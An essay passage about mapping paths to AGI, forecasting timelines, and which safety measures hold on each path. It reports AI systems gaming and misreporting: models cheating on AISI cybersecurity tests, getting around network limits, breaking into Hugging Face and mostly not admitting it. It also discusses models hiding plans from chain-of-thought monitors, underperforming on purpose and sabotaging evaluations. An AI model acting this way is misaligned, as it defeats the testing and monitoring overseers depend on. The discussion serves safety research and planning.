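The group placed these on a grid with one axis for a child's individual abilities and another for social learning. They couldn't agree on a starting point, because researchers with different approaches began from different places. They also deliberately left out the routes between milestones, because any fixed order would have favoured one camp. Researchers who worked on robots or deep learning expected perception and movement to come before language, while those who favoured logic often expected the reverse.

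This neutrality made the roadmap acceptable to everyone but nearly useless for telling the paths apart, because every approach leads through the same milestones and is about equally likely to reach them. Adams and colleagues offered only a rule of thumb for overall progress. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the listed abilities would be interesting, 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would be almost there. They acknowledged they had no precise measure.

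Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), report that participants tended to recommend roadmaps that suited their own research. The organisers ended up comparing the task to climbing a mountain by one of many routes, with no way to tell from the bottom which is easiest. By 2019, AI had arguably completed up to half of the milestones, though how much real progress this represented was debatable.

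Later progress has not followed a child's development. In 2025, AI models reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while robots still lacked a child's physical skills. The last 10% of abilities could include the hardest, so the rule of thumb is a poor guide to how much work remains.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, proposed to draw the routes themselves, with a method called scenario network mapping. It takes four half-day workshops, ideally with 15 to 20 experts:

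1. The experts identify the technologies behind today's AI, and what led to each.
2. One group works forward from the present, naming technologies that will probably contribute to AGI. Another starts from different visions of AGI and works backward to what each would require.
3. Everyone joins the two sets of results, votes on the most important items and looks for gaps.
4. The experts settle the final links and add milestones to the technologies.

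The result is a network whose arrows show which technologies contribute to others. Several routes can share a technology and then separate. The experts can also split any technology into smaller parts, which helps when nobody understands it well, and redraw the network as events unfold.

Such a map would be more useful than a list of milestones, but it has serious limits. Experts can only draw technologies they can imagine, so a truly new method would appear at most as a gap between the forward and backward routes. Voting could remove the unpopular ideas on which the exploratory path depends. The arrows also have no probabilities, which we would need to apply Bayes' rule. *A holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposes a related technique that would partly address this by combining many forecasts into a map with probabilities for the timing.

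Nobody appears to have published a full scenario network map by established AGI experts. Gruetzemacher and Paradice held one trial workshop with early-career researchers and used it to develop the procedure. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher's 2020 doctoral dissertation, also demonstrated a wide range of other forecasting techniques.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, a simpler exercise from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios that depend on whether AI research by AI leads to rapid growth or progress plateaus, and on whether one developer dominates or many compete. Policymakers can use this framework easily, but it leaves little room for the fast progress that supporters of the scaling path expect even without AI doing AI research, or for a plateau that ends when someone finds a new method.

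### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasts provide another test, since people who expect different paths should expect different dates. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated the speed of progress. He included his own forecasts, some of which he made in August 2025 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

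| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
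| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030. His main mistake was being unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

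Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods, such as about a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were fairly close, although the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Over longer periods, a wrong guess about the trend has more time to grow into a large error.

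Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could have made more than half of the respondents right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, among both enthusiasts and sceptics.

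The best-known recent dates for AGI come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

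These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. On that condition, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional chance is therefore about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

The answer also depends on what the panel will agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report presented similar predictions about other panellists' views as if they were ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

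The 2026 survey already looks dated. It closed on 11 May, before AI solved two Millennium problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Experts in the 2026 survey also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so one of those doublings had already happened.

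Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares named forecasters' dates for AGI. Only Todd moved the date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make that revision now. The comparison doesn't show that anyone could have predicted theirs, but several swings in three years suggest that people react strongly to the latest models.

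### Whether fast progress favours one path

Most of the misses in Todd's list depend on whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so a dozen surprises may amount to little more than one. That surprise is still evidence against an early plateau and against the view that great mathematical discoveries were out of reach for language models. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025 and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

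It is much weaker evidence on the other questions. Supporters of scaling can say that known methods kept working and the trend continued. Supporters of the loop can point to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives especially quickly. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. But its early stages would look much the same if people had done nearly all the research. Supporters of exploration can answer that the faster trend began with a new method, reasoning models.

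The pattern of the forecast errors is more informative than their average size. The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, while forecasts about jobs and economic output held up. This fits both a version of scaling in which ability grows fastest where checking is easy and Sutskever's view that models learn narrowly from enormous amounts of practice. We could tell these explanations apart if models made equally surprising progress on work that is hard to check, such as managing a company, without a new method of learning.

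The LEAP dates don't favour a path either. A median of 2050 could reflect slow scaling, a long search or doubt that companies will sell such a system at the required price. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more advance as large as the transformer could also expect AGI before 2050, since the waiting-time formula gives even odds of such an advance by about 2035. To learn which path the experts expect, a survey would have to ask them for one date assuming known methods are enough and another assuming they aren't.

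## Which safety measures hold on which path

The evidence doesn't yet single out one path, so anyone planning safety work has to make assumptions about how AGI will arrive. Google DeepMind states its assumptions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the company's plan for preventing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. The plan covers AI at least as capable as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It deals mainly with misuse by people and with misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.

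The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with acceptable goals. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they couldn't trust.

### Five assumptions

| Assumption | What the plan builds on it | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Methods that fit into today's way of training models | If progress stalls, people need the plan less. If a new paradigm takes over, many of its methods no longer fit |
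| AI will not stop at human level | AI that helps people to supervise AI | People could supervise AI by themselves |
| The date is uncertain, and 2030 is plausible | Measures that developers can apply at short notice | Slower research with stronger guarantees would have had time to finish |
| Progress may accelerate | AI that does a growing share of safety work | People have more time to notice and fix problems |
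| Capability grows without large jumps | Repeated testing, and planning only a few steps ahead | Dangers that the plan postpones arrive before anyone is ready |

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as learning and search that make ever more efficient use of growing compute and data. Their examples of a departure are systems that barely learn and digital copies of human brains. By this definition, LeCun's world models belong to the current paradigm, since they learn from data and search through possible actions. But some of the plan's safety measures depend on much narrower conditions, such as a model that reasons in readable text. A new design could defeat those measures even if the current paradigm continued, as the plan assumes.

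The last assumption concerns jumps relative to compute and research effort, not calendar time. If AI did ten years of research in one year, capability could rise by ten years' worth in that year without violating the assumption. The plan would then work only if safety research sped up as well. The plan can also handle surprises if they are moderate, rare and limited to a few skills.

The first and last assumptions could fail together. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough paradigm shift could change the rate of progress, so developers might lose their methods and their warning time at the same time.

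The plan puts off addressing some dangers until there is more evidence about them. These include AI that edits its own weights and goals that drift as a model learns while in use. Continual learning could bring both about sooner, even without a paradigm shift.

### Tests before release

Google DeepMind first assesses whether a model could cause severe harm. For each danger, the company sets a worrying test score, forecasts when a model will reach it, and prepares safeguards by then. This suits the scaling path, where general ability is fairly predictable. Shah and colleagues cite a finding that researchers can predict average scores on broad tests to within about 20 percentage points when compute rises tenfold. They also searched for single tasks on which models had jumped from guessing to over 90% correct, and found only a few. The two they describe followed compute increases of about tenfold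 or more. A developer who tests after smaller increases would have a good chance of seeing such a jump coming, though a 20-point error is large enough for a forecast to miss a threshold by one model generation.

A model can also become more capable after it has passed testing. If users discover a better way to prompt a released model or connect it to tools, everyone with access can use abilities that nobody has tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, and has suggested testing at intervals throughout a system's life, which fits the iterative path better than a single test at the end of development.

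Evaluation scores may be wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. For example, they looked up answers online or got around network restrictions. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model can also deliberately underperform, which makes it look less dangerous than it is.

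Tests before release come too late in a self-improvement loop, because a company can use a model for research long before selling it. Testing can also be dangerous. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. It also reports that fast development and rising compute costs are straining testers. One remedy is to let AI do more of the testing, but IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that this gives a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had already helped debug the systems that evaluated them.

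Testers on the exploratory path may not know what to look for. If a system keeps learning, as Byrnes expects, it could fail a test today and work out the answer next week. The test would measure what the system knew that day rather than what it is able to do.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

A language model usually works through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps and using them in later ones. A person or a second model can read this text, called the chain of thought, and look for signs of bad intentions. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents cheated during training and often wrote down their plan to do so. A monitor that read the reasoning caught significantly more cheating than one that saw only the agents' actions.

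However, the text is not a full record of the computation. A model can reach its answer for reasons it doesn't write down, or hide information in harmless-looking sentences. Developers can make the problem worse by punishing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may then keep cheating without mentioning it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere therefore called the method promising but fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

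Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study in which OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to alter their written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. These early results were reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily conceal a plan.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI, found that by December 2026 many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving things out when told to. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a harmful act would require long reasoning,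 but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

This decline happened without any paradigm shift, so written reasoning is an unreliable safeguard even on the scaling path. A self-improvement loop could speed up the decline. Shah and colleagues think that reasoning that people can't read might make models considerably more capable, and an automated search for better designs would favour such reasoning unless developers included readability in the score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that technical and commercial pressure could end people's access to readable reasoning.

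On the exploratory path, there may be no text to read. A system of LeCun's kind plans with lists of numbers that represent predicted situations. Its developers could train it to describe its plans in words, but they would have to check that the descriptions were true.

### Rules triggered by training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can measure the model's abilities.

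The rule works best on the scaling path, where the most capable models are usually among those that took the most compute to train. Even there, a fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^25 training operations today will take about 4 × 10^22 in five years. The threshold would still cover the newest models from the largest companies, but many smaller developers could by then reach today's level without crossing it. The threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers, which can add a great deal of ability.

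A new method that needs little compute would immediately fall below the EU's compute threshold. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI could reach human level with about 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-hundredth of that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 would catch it, but regulators would then have to watch everyone who can run ten Nvidia H100 chips for a month, and most of the models they found would be harmless.

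If early versions of a new method use compute wastefully, as some critics expect, the threshold is more likely to cover them. A first version that needed a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes's mature one would take 2 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would apply. The threshold might therefore cover the first such system but miss later ones that need less compute. The Act also allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities, but this helps only if officials know that the model exists and have time to act.

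In a self-improvement loop, a company could improve its algorithms quickly while each training run stayed the same size. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A rule based on training compute can cover such a company's models, but regulators who watch only compute won't notice that its research has sped up.

### Using AI to do safety research

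Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the mental work in safety research, because people alone couldn't keep up. One method they favour is amplified oversight, in which, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a person decides which answer is right. The person has to understand the criticisms but doesn't have to find the flaws unaided.

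Using AI for safety research could help on the scaling and iterative paths, and it becomes almost unavoidable if AI rapidly speeds up its own development. It is less clear that AI will speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. Shah and colleagues expect similar gains at first, since both involve writing code, preparing data and running experiments. In the longer term, they think either could benefit more.

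Suppose AI makes capabilities research four times faster but safety research only twice as fast, because people must check the safety results. A safety problem that would have taken two years to solve now takes one. In that year, capabilities advance as much as they would have in four years without AI. The solution therefore arrives a year earlier but has to work on much stronger models.

Safety research done by AI systems is hard to check, which is a serious obstacle. If a system falsely reports that a model is safe, the mistake may stay hidden until the model does harm, whereas someone will discover a false report of a faster way to train models by trying it. According to Help Net Security, AISI named safety research as an area where successful cheating is especially dangerous for this reason.

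Google DeepMind hopes that, in the longer term, each generation of aligned AI will help to align the next. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that only their first line of defence, training the model to be aligned, makes this possible. Access limits and monitoring may stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do research as well as it can. If training produces a model with bad goals, the company also loses the help it hoped to have in aligning the next generation.

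Byrnes doubts that AI help will be enough on the exploratory path. He expects language models to remain useful tools, not become independent researchers. He also thinks that by the time brain-like AI could contribute to safety research, it could invent superintelligence with little further work. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view of language models, although Alpöge guided the work and few subjects allow a computer to check the result, and it has no bearing on his claim about brain-like AI.

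### Theory that does not depend on the design

Some researchers look for results that would apply to any capable AI, whatever its design. One example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how systems that pursue goals reason and act. Shah and colleagues regard agent foundations and formal methods, which use proofs to show that a program meets its specification, as long-term bets that could provide more safety. They leave both out of their main plan because AGI might come first.

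A slow exploratory search would therefore suit this work best, because the theory would have time to mature and its results would still apply after a change of method. If scaling leads to AGI by 2030, the theory will probably be unfinished. AI that is good at mathematics could help finish it sooner, since a proof checker can confirm each result. But the checker can't confirm that a theorem's definition of "safe" is the one people need. For example, a system proven never to take a forbidden action could still cause harm through an action that wasn't forbidden.

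Ordinary computer security also applies to almost any design, and it is available now. A system with no access to a bank's payment network can't make payments through it, whether it is a language model or something new. These measures are less reliable against more capable systems, which are better at finding ways around them. In AISI's tests, current models already got around some of the network limits.

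### Who writes the goals

Much of the recent optimism about alignment comes from experience with language models. In the essay *How hard a problem is alignment*, a researcher who has become less worried over the past five years attributes the change mainly to the properties of these models and to progress in aligning them. The researcher guesses that the field has done 10% to 20% of the necessary work.

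In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts that today's models generally seem nice, but argues that the reason would not apply to brain-like AI. A language model is trained to predict what a person would write next, and this training also leads it to write the same thing. People who act kindly in a text usually don't turn out to be secret schemers, so a model that imitates them mostly isn't one either.

Brain-like AI would learn about people without copying them. In Byrnes's example, someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns what queuing leads to, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. The AI's goals would depend on its reward function, the code that scores what happens to it. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes an AI care about people. Without such a function, Byrnes expects the AI to act kindly only while that serves its goals.

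His argument depends on how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation, which he puts at 99%. He illustrates this with made-up chances of producing a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10^50 |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings of its answers | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

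Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in this example, or 95%. But the count starts from random characters, so much of pretraining's share comes from producing readable text at all. The later stages still make success 300 times more likely. They have also grown much larger since then, and Byrnes says concern about scheming should rise as they grow. On his account, language models could therefore lose some of their good behaviour before any paradigm shift.

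The cheating AISI observed is consistent with this prediction. However, AISI found that stronger models didn't cheat more than weaker ones, and it attributes the behaviour mainly to how developers trained the models. If so, better training might reduce it. Which safety lessons transfer to a new system would also depend on how much it still learned by imitation, and some researchers expect early versions to combine both methods.

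LeCun draws the opposite conclusion about new designs. He argues that training can only make a language model less likely to give a bad answer, whereas a system that plans towards an explicit objective would be easier to direct. Its developers could add guardrails, rules that exclude any plan with a forbidden outcome. The advantages are that the system would check every plan before acting and that developers could change a rule without retraining the whole system.

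But a guardrail can check only what the system predicts. An encoder that omits the leaves on a tree might also omit something the guardrail needs. A planner that searches for the highest score will also tend to find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a million harmful plans would score better than any harmless one, and the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000. Ten harmful plans get through, and the planner chooses the one with the highest score.

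Byrnes and LeCun both expect a system that acts on an explicit objective, but they disagree about whether people can write a good one. Experience with simpler systems favours Byrnes. He cites a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. LeCun's supporters can reply that developers would find such loopholes in weak systems and close them, but this holds only if progress is gradual, which Byrnes doubts. Nobody has yet built either kind of system that is advanced enough to settle the question.

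### Dividing a safety budget

A funder can't wait for this dispute to end, but can work out how much depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one safety method works on language models and another is more general. If a funder spends the whole budget on the first, it cuts the risk of disaster by 50% if the paradigm lasts and by 5% if it doesn't. The general method cuts the risk by 20% either way. If p is the chance of a paradigm shift, the average cut from the language-model method is

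50 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 50 − 45p

This equals 20 when p is two-thirds, so a funder who must choose one method should choose the general one only if a shift is more than about 67% likely.

Most funders can divide their money, and the first million usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose each method's effect grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so half the money buys 71% of the full effect. Suppose also that the reductions from the two methods add together.

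| Chance of a shift | Average cut, all on language models | Average cut, all on the general method | Best share for the general method | Average cut with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38.8% | 20% | 21% | 43.6% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 20% | 35% | 34.0% |
| 67% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 28.3% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 20% | 82% | 22.1% |

The sharp switch at two-thirds disappears, and the best split gives both methods some money in every row. With even odds of a shift, that split cuts the risk by 52% if the paradigm lasts and by 16% if it doesn't. Both reductions are larger than those from spending everything on language models.

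Dividing the money also reduces the harm from a wrong forecast. A funder who believes that a shift is 25% likely will give the general method 21% of the money. If the true chance is 75%, that split still cuts the risk by 23.6% on average, compared with 25.8% for the best possible split and 16.3% for spending everything on language models.

Where a funder should spend the next dollar depends on what others already fund. If 95% of all safety money went to methods for language models and a shift were as likely as not, an extra dollar would achieve about three times as much on the general method as on those for language models. It would achieve more on the general method even if a shift were impossible, because hardly anyone would have done the easy work on it.

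These results assume diminishing returns, which may not describe theory well, since half of a proof may be worth nothing. If the general method has no effect until it has the whole budget, splitting the budget wastes the share spent on that method, and the two-thirds rule applies again. A funder therefore needs to ask both how likely a paradigm shift is and whether a small theory programme would produce useful results along the way.
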